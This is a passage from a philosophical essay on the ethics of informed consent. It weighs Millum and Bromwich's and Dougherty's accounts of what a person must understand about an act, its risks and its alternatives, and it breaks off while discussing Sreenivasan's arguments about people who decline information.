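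People can fail to use a good opportunity to understand what they are consenting to. In an example from Bromwich and Millum, Dawn sees an advertisement for an asthma study that pays up to $260 and decides to join. The researcher sends her a clear consent form and sets aside time to discuss it. Dawn stops reading after two minutes, is too embarrassed to admit it, and asks only when they can start. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be valid, even if she has made a poor decision.

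### Whether consent becomes an empty ritual

If Dawn's consent can be valid, it may seem that researchers need only recite the risks and collect a signature. An account that never requires patients to understand the risks might seem to excuse the hospital routine that Bair criticizes.

On Millum and Bromwich's account, much current practice is unacceptable. They complain that many consent forms look like a website's terms and conditions, with pages of dense legal language in small print. People have learned to agree to such documents without reading them, so the format suggests that nobody expects them to understand. Researchers who know this and use such forms anyway, when they have better ways to inform people, may be exercising the kind of control that invalidates consent.

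Test results are also still useful evidence of whether people had a real opportunity to understand. A few people who miss a risk after a clear explanation may not have been listening, but if nearly everyone misses it, the explanation was probably at fault. Almost none of the parents in Vellore understood how the trial worked, and it is hard to believe that so many of them wasted a good opportunity to understand it. Researchers would still need to test understanding, but more to improve their explanations than to decide whose consent counts.

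Disclosure can be useful even if the patient takes in none of it. Dougherty notes that disclosure helps the public trust professionals and protects patients from malpractice by making professionals easier to hold to account. For example, a relative or a journalist can read a consent form that the patient ignored.

This does not fully answer the objection, because a researcher could explain the risks very well and still enrol someone who learned nothing about them. That may be acceptable in Dawn's asthma study, but it is much more troubling for a brain implant like Billy's. In that case, Millum and Bromwich rely on a separate duty to help people decide well.

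The case is harder if no available explanation would help the person understand. Dougherty requires the researcher to take only reasonable steps, and Millum and Bromwich criticize ineffective explanations when there are better alternatives. If there are none, the researcher's disclosure is not clearly at fault on either account, even though the person has had no real opportunity to understand. Anyone who thinks the consent is still invalid has to argue that the consent-giver must understand something, however well the consent-seeker has behaved.

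## What must be understood for there to be consent at all

Even critics of the standard view think a person must understand something in order to consent. Suppose a physician asks to draw a patient's blood, and he mishears this as a question about highway traffic and says "yes." She has explained everything in plain words, and he is competent and under no pressure. His "yes" still doesn't permit her to draw his blood, because he was talking about traffic. If he sees the needle and asks what she is doing, he isn't withdrawing permission, because he never gave any.

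Millum and Bromwich add a version in which he thinks the physician is asking to bill his credit card. This time he does give permission, but only for the bill. If people could consent to an act without understanding anything about it, nothing would determine whether his "yes" was consent to the blood test or to the payment.

### Three things a person must understand

Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person must understand that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to permit. They think understanding these three things is enough.

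The first two are conditions for performing the act of consenting. A man who signs a consent form believing that he is confirming his address has not consented to anything, because he did not know what his signature was for. Researchers rarely have to explain this, since most adults know what signing a consent form does. Millum and Bromwich say that researchers presumably have to explain it where signing is not a familiar way of agreeing.

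They suggest that few research participants may fall short of this minimum. But in the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled, about a quarter of trial participants did not know that taking part was voluntary, which gives some reason for doubt. Someone who thinks he has to join may not realize that anyone is asking for his permission. Some of these people, though, had probably known when they joined and then forgotten. Others may have known how to refuse but feared the consequences, as many of the parents in Vellore did. That fear casts doubt on whether they agreed freely, but they could still have understood what they were agreeing to.

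### Which description of the act

The third item is harder to specify because every act has countless true descriptions. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a doctor who draws blood is doing something to someone's body. She is also moving the tip of a steel cylinder north-north-east at 3 km/h and disturbing molecules in ways that neither she nor the patient could describe. The first description seems to give the patient too little information, and the others contain details he has no use for.

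Millum and Bromwich choose between descriptions by asking what consent is for. Valid consent changes what one person may do to another, so the person giving it has to understand how the other's duties will change. A patient who agrees to a blood test releases the doctor from her duty not to put a hypodermic needle into his arm and take some blood. He must know about the needle and the blood, but he need not know how fast the needle will move. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who thinks that his doctor, an amateur artist, wants to draw a picture of his blood. When he agrees to let her "draw" it, he does not release her from her duty not to put a needle into his arm.

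This also explains how people can consent to experiences they have never had. Ezra is a virgin and doesn't know what sex will feel like. But he knows how and where his partner Daria proposes to touch him, and his right over his body is a right against being touched in those ways. Millum and Bromwich think his consent is valid, even though the experience turns out to be nothing like sex in films.

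### What goes without saying

Consent can have limits that nobody states. When a doctor asks "Can I draw your blood?", a patient who has come for a diagnosis will take her to mean a small sample, drawn from one arm with a thin needle. If a nurse removed two full pints and then said that he had agreed to a blood draw, Millum and Bromwich say, she would be deliberately misconstruing the conversation. She would have had to ask explicitly to take two pints or to put the needle in his foot. Consent can also have unstated time limits. When Yusef tells Shannon that she may kiss him, he means now or very soon, so she would have to ask again if she wanted to kiss him tomorrow.

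Millum and Bromwich use the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, to explain how people grasp these limits. Grice observed that speakers often convey more than their words literally mean, because listeners assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. For example, when a doctor asks to insert a needle, the patient does not wonder whether the doctor means a gramophone needle.

Two people can understand each other without picturing the same thing. If Freya texts Massimo that she is outside in her car, he may imagine a red Corvette and find a white Mini, but he has understood her message. On Millum and Bromwich's account, consent depends on which acts each person takes the words to cover. If *G* is the set of acts the consent-giver takes the request to cover, and *S* is the set the consent-seeker means, the consent covers *G* ∩ *S*, the acts that belong to both.

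They test this on Vincent, who is about to have a muscle biopsy. Dr Al-Bishi asks whether she may insert a needle into his arm. She plans to use a gun needle, which is much wider than the kind used for blood tests. The consent form describes it accurately and she offers to show him the equipment, but Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines an ordinary hypodermic needle and would refuse if he knew how wide the real one was. Whether he has consented depends on what the two of them took "needle" to cover:

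| What Vincent takes "needle" to cover | What Dr Al-Bishi means | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | A gun needle |
| A hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

Vincent pictures the wrong needle in all three cases, but in the first he has still consented to the right one.

It may be impossible to say which row describes a real patient. Millum and Bromwich accept that it can be hard to find out what someone understood, but sometimes there may be nothing to find out. Vincent, for example, may never have considered whether "needle" included very wide ones. If he would say on seeing the needle that he had no idea medical needles came in that size, he probably agreed to a medical needle of any kind. If he would say that this was not what he agreed to, he probably had something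 narrower in mind, but he might say so only because he wished he had refused.

Some philosophers, including Larry Alexander and Heidi Hurd, deny that consent requires communication, because they think it is a state of mind that words merely report. Millum and Bromwich reply with the example of a car owner whose friend asks to borrow her car. She says that she will think about it. The friend correctly predicts that she will agree, and takes the car without waiting for an answer. The owner has good reason to be outraged. This reply is not decisive, because she had not yet made up her mind, so Alexander and Hurd could also say that she had not consented. But even on their view, consent requires some understanding, because a state of mind that permits a blood test has to be about a blood test.

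### Walker's rule and Sreenivasan's minimum

In a 2012 paper that Dougherty quotes, Tom Walker proposed a different way of choosing the description. On his account, if what a doctor is going to do fits a description that makes it wrong to do without specific consent, she must make sure her patient understands that it fits that description. It would be wrong to put a needle in a patient's arm without his specific consent, so he must understand that the doctor will do this. He need not understand that the needle will come from the left-hand drawer, because using a needle from that drawer doesn't require specific consent.

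The rule fits Tom Walker's wider view of when doctors need consent. In an Oxford seminar, *I wouldn’t have consented if I’d known that could happen*, he calls the requirement to obtain consent conditional, since doctors need consent for only some of what they do. In the 2012 paper he also distinguishes the information people need to consent from the information they might want in order to choose well.

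Walker's rule will often give the same result as Millum and Bromwich's account, because an act that is wrong without specific consent usually violates a right. A doctor can also apply it more easily, without working out what each party took the words to mean. But people will apply it differently if they disagree about what needs specific consent. Someone who agrees with Chwang may say that choosing between two equally good intravenous fluids by lot doesn't need it, while someone who shares PRIM&R's concern for research subjects may say that it does. Exposing a patient to a serious risk may also be wrong without specific consent. If so, Walker's rule would require her to understand more than he seems to intend.

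Sreenivasan's requirement sounds even weaker. In the 2003 paper that Dougherty quotes, he says that people must understand what it means to consent and have a basic description of what they will undergo, "injections, for example". Millum and Bromwich, who refer to his "ultra-minimal" understanding requirement, quote him as accepting that "consent cannot be entirely ignorant". In a later lecture, *Waiver or understanding?*, he argues that people can validly consent without understanding "(most of)" what researchers must disclose, which also leaves room for a minimum.

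Sreenivasan's list is almost the same as Millum and Bromwich's, but he reaches it for different reasons. His 2003 argument excuses participants from understanding the risks because independent reviewers have already judged the trial favourable to them. Millum and Bromwich say their minimum comes from what consenting is, so it is the same however dangerous the trial. They therefore expect to disagree with Sreenivasan about any study that is on balance risky for participants. His argument gives no reason to excuse people from understanding the risks of such a study, while on their account someone can consent without understanding those risks.

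### Why consenting requires understanding

Dougherty considers two reasons why someone must have a basic grasp of an act in order to consent to it. One is that consenting is something people do intentionally:

1. A person gives permission partly by willing that someone else have it, so she can consent only intentionally.
2. Nobody does something intentionally without being aware of doing it.
3. So a person who permits an act must be aware that she is permitting that act, and she must know which act it is.

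The other reason is that consent has to be consent to something. A "yes" permits some acts and not others, and a natural way to determine which is by what the person thinks she is permitting. The patient who thought he was approving a credit card payment intentionally gave permission, but not for the needle.

The second reason seems stronger. People can do things intentionally without knowing exactly what they are doing. For example, someone who picks a card from a face-down deck picks it intentionally without knowing which card it is. Perhaps someone can also intentionally permit an act without knowing exactly what she is permitting.

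Whichever reason we accept, a person can have the grasp she needs without believing that the act will happen. Dougherty's patient, for example, expected a camera but agreed to a biopsy as well. Dougherty compares him with a patient who trusts the nurse and believes that the physician will perform a biopsy. In Dougherty's view, that belief is incidental, and both patients consent because they have thought of a biopsy and agreed to it.

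This is a problem for one of Millum and Bromwich's formulations, which requires the consent-giver to understand that the other person "is going to" do the act. The patient who expects a camera does not understand this. But their account of shared understanding gives the right result, because both he and the nurse took his answer to cover a biopsy.

Being able to conceive of the act is not enough for consent. The patient who thought he was discussing traffic could easily have imagined a blood test, and the woman who said yes to a lung biopsy because she thought it meant a tube down her throat could easily have imagined an incision. But neither was agreeing to the act the doctor had in mind.

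### Agreeing to a surprise

Dougherty raises a new objection to the requirement to understand the act. A friend asks Cameron for permission to do something as a surprise, without saying what it is, and Cameron agrees. This looks like consent, and it seems to be intentional and aimed at whatever the friend is going to do, yet Cameron has almost no idea what that is. If it is enough for Cameron to understand the act under a description as vague as "a surprise", the requirement excludes hardly anything.

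A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron does have some idea of what might happen. People know roughly what sort of thing a friend means by a surprise, and Cameron has agreed to anything of that sort. If the friend throws a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain of not having agreed to it, even though it was surprising. The reply explains this complaint well, because a punch was not among the acts Cameron had in mind.

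In Dougherty's harder version of the case, the friend gently strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which makes Cameron's fingers curl up involuntarily. Cameron had never experienced this and did not know it was possible, so it was not among the surprises Cameron had imagined. Even so, it is tempting to say that Cameron consented to it.

The defender could insist that nobody can consent to something they cannot conceive of, and justify the stroke in another way. By agreeing to a surprise, Cameron has shown a desire for a new experience, and perhaps the friend may act on that desire. Normally it is wrong to touch someone without asking, even if they would like it. The defender would have to say that this case is an exception because consent is impossible.

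Dougherty is inclined to accept the defender's replies, but he endorses the requirement only tentatively because he finds the two sides closely balanced and sees no straightforward way to decide between them. He concludes that either the requirement demands surprisingly little or the case for it is weaker than people have thought.

The curling fingers may be less of a problem than Dougherty suggests. Cameron could not have foreseen the effect, but anyone can imagine a friend touching their forearm. On Millum and Bromwich's account, Cameron would be in much the same position as Ezra, who knew how Daria would touch him but not what it would be like. The exception for desire also seems unnecessary if Cameron's agreement covered harmless touching in general. An act that was new to Cameron under every description would be a more difficult case, but it is hard to think of one that a friend could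 perform.

### How coarse a description can be

If people can agree to a range of acts, they need not be able to list every act in it. Someone who tells a house guest to take anything from the fridge may have forgotten what is there. The guest still knows exactly what she may take, because the description has a clear boundary even though it is very general. The owner cannot complain if she takes the last of the cheese.

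One of Millum and Bromwich's examples of a very general description, "I would like to do something to your body", has no such boundary. Context might supply one, since a patient who hears this from a dentist will probably think of his teeth. But the less the consent-seeker says, the more both people have to rely on their own assumptions, which may differ.

Suppose a surgeon asks to open a patient's abdomen and remove whatever is diseased, and she agrees. Both of them take this to include her appendix. He also takes it to include a kidney, but she was thinking only of small things like an appendix. On Millum and Bromwich's account, her consent covers only what both of them took the request to cover, so he may remove the appendix but not the kidney. A vague request is therefore a poor way to obtain broad permission.

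A clear boundary is not always enough either. Suppose the friend shows Cameron a sealed box and asks to use whatever is inside on Cameron's arm. They agree about what this covers, because the box holds only one object. Cameron has little to complain about if the object is a feather, but can make the same complaint as about the punch if it is a scalpel. The request covers both objects equally precisely, so precision cannot explain the difference.

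One explanation is that Cameron took the request to cover only the kinds of things friends normally use for surprises. Another is that Cameron was relying on the surprise being harmless. Dougherty notes that one could reasonably hold that someone who agrees to a surprise need not understand what kind of act it will be, but must be aware of any risk of harm. On that view, Helen could consent without a clear idea of what the surgeon would do inside her neck, but she would have to know what it might do to her voice.

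## Whether risks and alternatives must be understood

People often agree to things without knowing the risks or the reasons, and their consent can still seem valid. Millum and Bromwich give two examples. If a friend asks to use your car for an hour and you say yes, she has your permission, even if you never ask why she needs it. In an early drug trial, even the researcher may not know the risks, yet people commonly think volunteers can validly consent to take the drug. Millum and Bromwich conclude that valid consent does not require understanding an act's risks or purpose.

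The examples do not support such a broad conclusion. The car's owner may not know what the trip is for, but she usually knows that the car may come back damaged, which is the main risk of lending it. The drug trial, like the earlier cases of the drug with four risks, shows only that volunteers need not understand risks that nobody has discovered. They should still understand the known risks.

Bromwich and Millum set two tests for an account of consent. It must leave valid consent possible, and it must explain why consent fails without each condition it lists. A requirement to understand every risk fails the first test. A requirement to understand the known risks may pass it, but its defenders still have to explain why ignorance of a known risk would leave the doctor's duty in place.

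Millum and Bromwich argue that a missing fact doesn't invalidate consent just because it would have changed the person's mind. They imagine that beards make Miguel, the lung cancer patient, extremely anxious, and that the head of his vaccine trial has a bushy one. His oncologist doesn't think to mention it. Miguel would have refused if he had known, but they think his consent is clearly valid. Taylor, who denies that Courtney agreed to store Stalin's skis, would presumably disagree.

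In another version, the oncologist deliberately hides a risk, but Miguel has already heard about it elsewhere and agrees anyway. His consent seems valid, and one explanation is that he understood the risk. Millum and Bromwich's explanation is that the oncologist tried to control his decision and failed. Both explanations fit the case, so it does not help us choose between them. A better test would be a case where someone does not know about a known risk even though nobody hid it or explained it badly.

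### The Absolute Position Principle

Dougherty provides such a test, but he starts with other defects in consent. A child may be too young to consent to an operation, and the doctor can do nothing to change that. If a patient signs a form while a third person holds a gun to his head, his consent is invalid even if the doctor cannot stop the gunman. Valid consent therefore requires a minimum of capacity and freedom, even when the consent-seeker has done all she can.

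Dougherty generalizes this into the Absolute Position Principle: if one person knows that another made a choice because he was not in a good enough position to make it, she cannot use that choice to justify interfering with his body or property. The principle is "absolute" because the standard for a good enough position does not depend on what she could do to improve his position. The standard does vary with the choice, so getting a tattoo and riding a roller coaster, for example, require different degrees of sobriety.

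A person's position also includes what he knows. Dougherty argues that to be in a good enough position, a person needs to know what the act might lead to and what he could do instead. This gives Dougherty a reason to require understanding of risks and alternatives even when no one has failed to disclose them.

He defends the principle by asking why people need consent. Their rights protect them from others, but they must be able to relax this protection, or they would miss out on valuable dealings with other people. They would lose those dealings if valid consent required too much, and would have too little protection if it required too little.

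In an online discussion of the paper at the University at Buffalo (2021), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar asks what determines how much information is enough. Saying "a reasonable amount" doesn't explain what makes the amount reasonable. Choosing the amount that has the best consequences would make people's rights depend on future results. This second objection seems to apply to Dougherty's appeal to valuable dealings.

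But Dougherty can consider consequences when setting a general standard without considering them each time someone consents. Legislators may do the same when they set the minimum age for signing contracts, and a court need not then ask whether a particular contract turned out well. It is harder to say where the standard lies, and Dougherty leaves this to further work on the interests at stake in each kind of consent.

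### The refugee's thumbs-up

Dougherty's test is the case of the trapped refugee, which he calls "No Shared Language". The medic has three options:

- Move him now, with a 50 percent risk of paralysing him.
- Wait for engineers who can rescue him safely, with a 10 percent chance that the shelter collapses and kills him first.
- Support the structure with a beam, which would crush his foot.

Her gestures convey only the idea of moving him, and he gives a thumbs-up.

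The medic has hidden nothing and has taken every reasonable step to explain. The refugee also understands the act, because he knows she is proposing to move him. If his consent is still invalid, the reason must be that he does not know about the paralysis or the other options. Dougherty accepts this explanation.

In Dougherty's view, the medic cannot get valid consent, and doing nothing is also dangerous, so she must act in the refugee's best interests. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a bridge, unaware that it will collapse. If there is no time to ask the man, a bystander may hold him back. Dougherty adds that a person's interests plausibly include their preferences and values as well as their health.

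He does not say which option is best for the refugee, and the thumbs-up may not match it. Suppose death has a badness of 1, paralysis *p* and a crushed foot *f*. The expected harm is 0.5*p* from moving him and 0.1 from waiting, so moving him is better only if paralysis is less than a fifth as bad for him as death (*p* < 0.2). Someone who thinks he could live well with paralysis might rate it that low, but someone who dreads it would rather wait. If the beam removes the danger of collapse, it is better than waiting as long as *f* is below 0.1. The medic cannot ask the refugee how he would rank these outcomes, so she may have to guess what is best for him.

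As worded, the Absolute Position Principle does not clearly support Dougherty's verdict on the refugee. The medic knows that the refugee is ignorant, but she does not know that he gave a thumbs-up because of his ignorance. He may be in such pain that he would accept the risk of paralysis to get out. Dougherty does not think a failure to disclose invalidates consent if it made no difference to the decision, and one might say the same here. To get his verdict, we have to apply the principle to anyone who chooses from too poor a position, whether or not a better position would have changed the choice. This is closer to Dougherty's own summary, which is roughly that a person validly consents only if he is in a good enough position to decide.

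The principle applies only when the consent-seeker knows about the other person's poor position. Helen's surgeon did not know that she had missed the warning, so under the principle the surgeon could rely on her "yes". The summary has no such condition, so it implies that Helen's consent is invalid if permanent hoarseness is a major risk. Dougherty probably prefers the stricter reading, because he says he has argued elsewhere that a third person's threat can invalidate consent even if the consent-seeker is unaware of it.

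Not knowing the alternatives seems less serious than not knowing the risks. If moving the refugee were perfectly safe, his thumbs-up would seem valid even without his knowing that engineers were on their way. In Dougherty's case, the alternatives matter because one may be much better for the refugee than being moved. Perhaps people need to know only about alternatives they would have a serious reason to prefer.

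### Knowing how bad a risk is without knowing what it is

Dougherty requires people to understand only central facts, such as the alternatives and the existence of major risks and benefits. He thinks a doctor may have to disclose minor side effects, and a researcher may have to disclose the purpose of a study, even though the patient or participant doesn't have to understand this information. He can therefore agree with Millum and Bromwich about lending a car.

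A person need not understand everything about a major risk either. Under Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle, failing to understand a fact does not invalidate consent if the consent-seeker has properly disclosed the fact, the person has tried to understand it, and he has accepted the risks of not understanding it.

Accepting a risk may seem to require understanding it. People who play contact sports accept the risk of brain damage because they know that concussions can cause it. A novice scuba diver who does not know that pressure increases with depth cannot be aware of the dangers of that pressure, and so seems unable to accept them.

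Dougherty replies that people can know how likely and how bad a harm is without knowing what kind of harm it is, as the patient does with the side effects. The diver could likewise accept a small chance of serious injury without knowing what pressure does to the body.

Suppose Helen had understood that the operation might make her hoarse but thought the hoarseness would last only a day. She would have known the kind of risk but not its size. Now suppose she could not follow the explanation of nerves and vocal cords, but understood that there was a small chance of a permanent and fairly serious problem. On Dougherty's view, she might then be able to accept the risk without knowing what kind of problem it was. In the original case, she knows neither the kind of risk nor its size, and she cannot accept the risk because she has not noticed it.

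The refugee could also accept a risk without knowing what it was. If the medic showed him that moving him had an even chance of injuring him very badly, and made the other options clear, he might not need to know that the injury would be paralysis. Dougherty denies only that the refugee can take responsibility for not knowing that there are risks or how large they are.

A harm's kind and its size are not always easy to separate, because how bad a harm is for someone can depend on what it is. Permanent hoarseness might be a nuisance for most patients but end a singer's career. If Helen is a singer and her surgeon tells her only that the possible harm is "fairly serious", she does not know how serious it would be for her. The surgeon could ask what she cares about most and warn her that she might not be able to sing again, but then she would also know much about the kind of harm. Dougherty's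 principle works better for harms that are about equally bad for nearly everyone.

### Billy and the duty of care

Millum and Bromwich explain differently why it can be wrong to act on an ignorant "yes". Billy, who ignored the briefing on his brain implant, knows what the surgeons will do but probably does not understand the serious risks. Millum and Bromwich agree that it may be wrong to enrol him. One possible reason is that the doctor did not properly disclose the risks because she used jargon or a form that was too complex. But the same problem can arise when the explanation is good.

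They answer that asking for consent has two functions. The main one is to get valid consent, so that nobody violates the person's rights. The other is to help people make decisions that fit their values, which they usually do better when they understand the relevant facts. The duty to help people decide well, which grows with the stakes, comes from this second function.

This explains why the biobank experts were reluctant to turn people away. People who misunderstand a low-risk study are unlikely to make a very bad decision by their own standards, so the duty to make sure they understand it is weak. The duty is much stronger when someone is deciding whether to join the first human trial of a new drug, or to have experimental brain stimulation instead of an approved therapy. Millum and Bromwich say that researchers should sometimes test understanding, partly to find out whether people know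 enough to make a good decision.

On Dougherty's view, whether Billy's consent is valid depends on what he knows about the dangers. Most people realize that brain surgery is dangerous, and Billy may have a rough idea of how dangerous it is even though he did not listen. If he thinks it is no riskier than having a tooth out, he probably does not know enough to consent to it. Whether it matters that he chose not to listen is a separate question.

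Millum and Bromwich's account seems to imply that the refugee's consent is valid. He and the medic both understand that she will move him, and she is not controlling his decision by withholding information, because she has no way to convey it. But she may have a duty of care not to move him if waiting is clearly better for him.

| Case | Dougherty | Millum and Bromwich |
|---|---|---|
| The refugee gives a thumbs-up | Invalid; the medic must do what is best for him | Apparently valid, but a duty of care may forbid moving him |
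| Billy ignores the briefing | Probably invalid, unless he has a rough idea of the major risks and the alternatives | Can be valid, but a duty of care may forbid the implant |
| Miguel is sure the vaccine is safe | Invalid if it has major risks | Can be valid, but his oncologist may have a duty to help him decide well |

### What depends on calling the consent invalid

The two accounts often lead to the same conclusion. On both, the doctor should not operate on Billy until Billy understands more, and the medic should not move the refugee if waiting is clearly better for him. But the reasons differ, and this can affect what people may do.

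A doctor who operates on Billy without valid consent violates his right over his own body, and the hope of helping future patients would hardly justify that. If his consent is valid, she still has a duty to help him decide well, which Millum and Bromwich consider less strict than the duty to get valid consent. She could give the duty to help him less weight if the study carried little risk, but she would need valid consent even to take a small blood sample.

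Validity also matters afterwards, because someone whose consent was invalid may have cause to ask for the results to be undone, as Millum and Bromwich point out in the case of the lawn blower. Suppose researchers record Billy's brain activity and he later learns about the risks. If his consent was invalid, he can complain that they never had permission to record it. If it was valid, he can leave the study, but he has less reason to demand that they delete the existing recordings.

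In the refugee's case, the dispute also affects who decides. If moving him and waiting are about equally good for him, then on Dougherty's view the medic can treat his thumbs-up as evidence of what he wants, but not as permission. On Millum and Bromwich's account, the thumbs-up permits her to move him. Their account seems to respect his answer more. But if he ends up paralysed and learns that engineers were on their way, telling him that he agreed to be moved would be a poor justification.

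The case is hard to judge fairly because medics have a duty to care for people. Suppose instead that a passer-by wants to move the refugee only to reach a bag trapped underneath him. She too knows about the risk of paralysis but cannot explain it, and he gives her a thumbs-up. She clearly may not move him. Her lack of concern for him is part of the reason, but she also seems to lack his permission to risk paralysing him, which favours Dougherty.

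Millum and Bromwich might reach the same result differently. On their account, consent covers only what both people took the request to cover. The refugee may have taken the gestures to mean an ordinary rescue, not one with about an even chance of paralysing him. If so, his thumbs-up does not cover what the passer-by plans to do. But Millum and Bromwich also distinguish an act from its risks. If a grave enough risk can change what someone has agreed to, the two accounts are more similar than they seem.

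### Risks that nobody knows

Risks that nobody knows about are a problem for Dougherty's Absolute Position Principle. The researcher who gave a radium enema in 1900, before anyone knew that radioactivity was harmful, did not fail in any duty to disclose. But the principle does not depend on what the researcher could have done, and a patient who knows nothing about the radiation seems to be in a poor position to choose. If so, his consent would be invalid, and so would the consent of any volunteer whose drug has an undiscovered major risk. One commenter in the University at Buffalo discussion objects that consent is surely valid when a doctor is innocently unaware of a risk that none of her contemporaries know about.

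Dougherty could reply that the principle applies only if the researcher knows about the patient's poor position, which the researcher in 1900 does not. But that reply would also make Helen's consent valid, and it does not fit his summary, which leaves out what the consent-seeker knows.

The Assumed Risk Principle does not solve the problem either. A researcher can warn volunteers that a new drug may have unknown risks, but she cannot tell them how likely or how bad these are. Dougherty says the refugee cannot take responsibility for not knowing how large the risks are. If volunteers cannot do so either, hardly anyone could consent to the first human trial of a drug. The principle helps even less with the patient in 1900, because nobody in the example warns him about unknown risks.

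A better reply starts from Dougherty's reason for accepting the Absolute Position Principle. Consent should protect people while leaving them free to have valuable dealings with others, and requiring them to know undiscovered facts would rule out most medical research. A good enough position could therefore mean having a rough idea of the major risks known to medicine at the time and how uncertain that knowledge is. The patient in 1900 could meet this standard, but the refugee does not, because he is unaware of a 50 percent risk that the medic knows about.

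This reply also deals with Millum and Bromwich's case in which an acquaintance of the participant has read an unpublished study that reports a new risk. One reader's knowledge does not make the risk known to medicine, so the participant can still give valid consent. If the researcher had read the study and hidden the risk, that failure to disclose would make the participant's consent invalid. The standard would change as medicine advances, but a particular doctor's inability to explain something would not lower it.

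One could object that a strict standard also prevents the refugee from consenting, so if we lower it to let volunteers join trials, perhaps we should lower it for him too. But the medic can still help him by acting in his best interests, whereas researchers can seldom justify a trial that way. The refugee therefore loses less than volunteers do by being unable to give valid consent.

Under this version of Dougherty's view, people who join the first human trial of a drug need not know what it will do to them, but they must realize that nobody knows how dangerous it is. Miguel does not meet even this requirement, because he is sure that his vaccine is safe.

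## Consent by people who decline information

Unlike Miguel, who did not choose to be ignorant of his vaccine's dangers, some people ask a doctor or researcher not to tell them something and agree to go ahead anyway. Many jurisdictions let patients and research participants waive disclosure of some or all of the information they are entitled to. In his Oxford lecture, Sreenivasan argues that anyone who thinks this option is justified cannot also hold that valid consent requires people to understand that information.

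His argument concerns people who do not already know what they decline to hear:

1. If valid consent requires a person to understand a fact, someone who does not understand it cannot give valid consent.
2. A person who declines to hear a fact she does not already know will not understand it.
3. People may justifiably decline to hear some facts and still consent to join a trial.
4. So valid consent does not require people to understand those facts.

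If a person may decline to hear a fact and still give valid consent, then valid consent cannot require her to understand that fact. Anyone who keeps the requirement for a fact must therefore give up the option to decline it. The standard view requires her to understand everything that researchers must disclose, so it is false if she may decline even one of those facts. A more modest requirement could still be correct if it covered only facts that nobody may decline.

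### Three people who would rather not know

Sreenivasan describes three people who might reasonably want to join a trial without hearing everything about it. One knows that too much information can lead people to decide badly, so she wants to hear only what she considers relevant. Another is dying, and a trial offers her last chance of an effective treatment. She trusts her doctor and has decided to join, but fears that the details of the risks and benefits would scare her off. The third is an altruist who wants to help science. The details don't matter to him, but he too fears that hearing them would scare him off.

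Sreenivasan modelled the dying patient and the altruist on cases in Carl Schneider's book *The Practice of Autonomy*. Schneider was interested in patients who want to know the facts but would rather let a relative or doctor decide, whereas the dying patient and the altruist want to decide for themselves without knowing all the facts.

Sreenivasan cites a survey by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt to show that people differ over what matters. He reports that 95 percent of ethics-board members rated the right to withdraw as extremely important, while only 58 percent of participants thought it very important to know. The difference between "extremely" and "very" is probably just his phrasing. His figures fit *Simplifying informed consent for biorepositories* (Beskow, Friedman and colleagues, 2010), in which both groups read a model consent form for a biobank and highlighted the sentences they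 thought most important. The study had 20 board members and 52 participants, so his percentages would correspond to 19 and 30 people.

| Group | Average share of sentences highlighted | Topics the group highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ethics-board members | 72.3% | Collecting basic personal information, access to medical records, length of storage |
| 12 researchers | 53.0% | The biobank's purpose, privacy protections, costs, access to individual results |
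| 52 participants | 40.4% | Individual results that participants might receive, privacy risks, large-scale data sharing |

These results suggest that a form written to satisfy an ethics board will contain much that participants consider unimportant, but they do not show that participants would rather not hear it. In a companion study by Beskow, Friedman and colleagues (2010), *Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking*, 56 people with diabetes read a two-page form and could open extra explanations on a tablet. Thirty-four highlighted nothing in the extra material as very important, while one highlighted 71 sentences. But participants opened about five of the sixteen explanations on average, so as a group they were hardly avoiding information.

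The survey also has little bearing on the dying patient and the altruist, who decline information because it might change their minds. Sreenivasan compares them to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that the Sirens' song could not lure him to his death. The comparison works if the dying patient expects a list of side effects to make her panic. It works less well if she suspects that the risks really are too high for her, because Ulysses knew what the Sirens did to sailors, but she may be avoiding a good reason to change her decision.

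The altruist can seem inconsistent because he says the details don't matter to him but expects them to change his mind. Perhaps he thinks the details shouldn't affect his decision but fears they would. Sreenivasan accepts that his attitude would be questionable in some frightening trials but thinks it could be perfectly reasonable in many others.

### Whether autonomy supports declining information

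Sreenivasan gives two arguments that respect for autonomy supports letting these people decline information. The first is that a person exercises autonomy when she chooses what to hear, because she shapes the conditions of her decision to fit her own values. Knowing less may make her decision about the trial less autonomous, but people can autonomously accept a limited loss of autonomy later. One can believe this and still deny that anyone can autonomously sell herself into slavery.

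Second, if researchers refuse to let her decline the information, she must listen to the whole disclosure or lose the chance to join the study. Sreenivasan says this forces her to decide under conditions she rejects, and that respect for autonomy cannot justify this. He leaves open whether some other value could.

He concludes that autonomy cannot be the reason valid consent requires understanding, because autonomy supports an option incompatible with that requirement. In his view, Jessica Berg and colleagues recognize every part of this argument in their legal textbook but still base the requirement on autonomy.

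One value can support two incompatible policies. Freedom of speech, for example, is a reason to let a heckler shout and also a reason to let the speaker finish. Autonomy could likewise be a reason to let people decline information and also a reason to make sure they understand what they authorize. But anyone who gives the second reason more weight has to explain why, which is hard when a dying patient has thought carefully about what she wants.

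The argument that requiring understanding forces information on people is more convincing for some trials than for others. Researchers need not enrol everyone who volunteers, and a condition for joining a trial does not necessarily override anyone's wishes. Few people would say that requiring kidney donors to understand the medical risks forces information on them. It is more serious to impose such a condition on a dying patient who has no other chance of treatment.

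In a blog post on Sreenivasan's lecture, Roger Crisp notes that a defender of autonomy might reject the conception of autonomy behind these arguments. Faden and Beauchamp, for example, ask whether a particular action is autonomous, so on their account the dying patient could autonomously decline the information and still not autonomously authorize the treatment. Crisp suggests asking which conception would be best to use, and says that the purpose of trials, promoting human health, might support one that considers a person's choices over time. But that purpose would support almost any conception that let more people enrol, so it is a poor guide to what participants need for their own protection.

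### Arguments that do not depend on autonomy

Sreenivasan offers two further arguments, addressed to people who do not base informed consent on autonomy. One appeals to the ordinary value of letting people decide for themselves, partly because they are usually the best judges of their own interests. But people judge their interests better when they know the relevant facts. The argument therefore gives more support to the validity of consent from someone who skips details she considers irrelevant than from someone who skips the risks.

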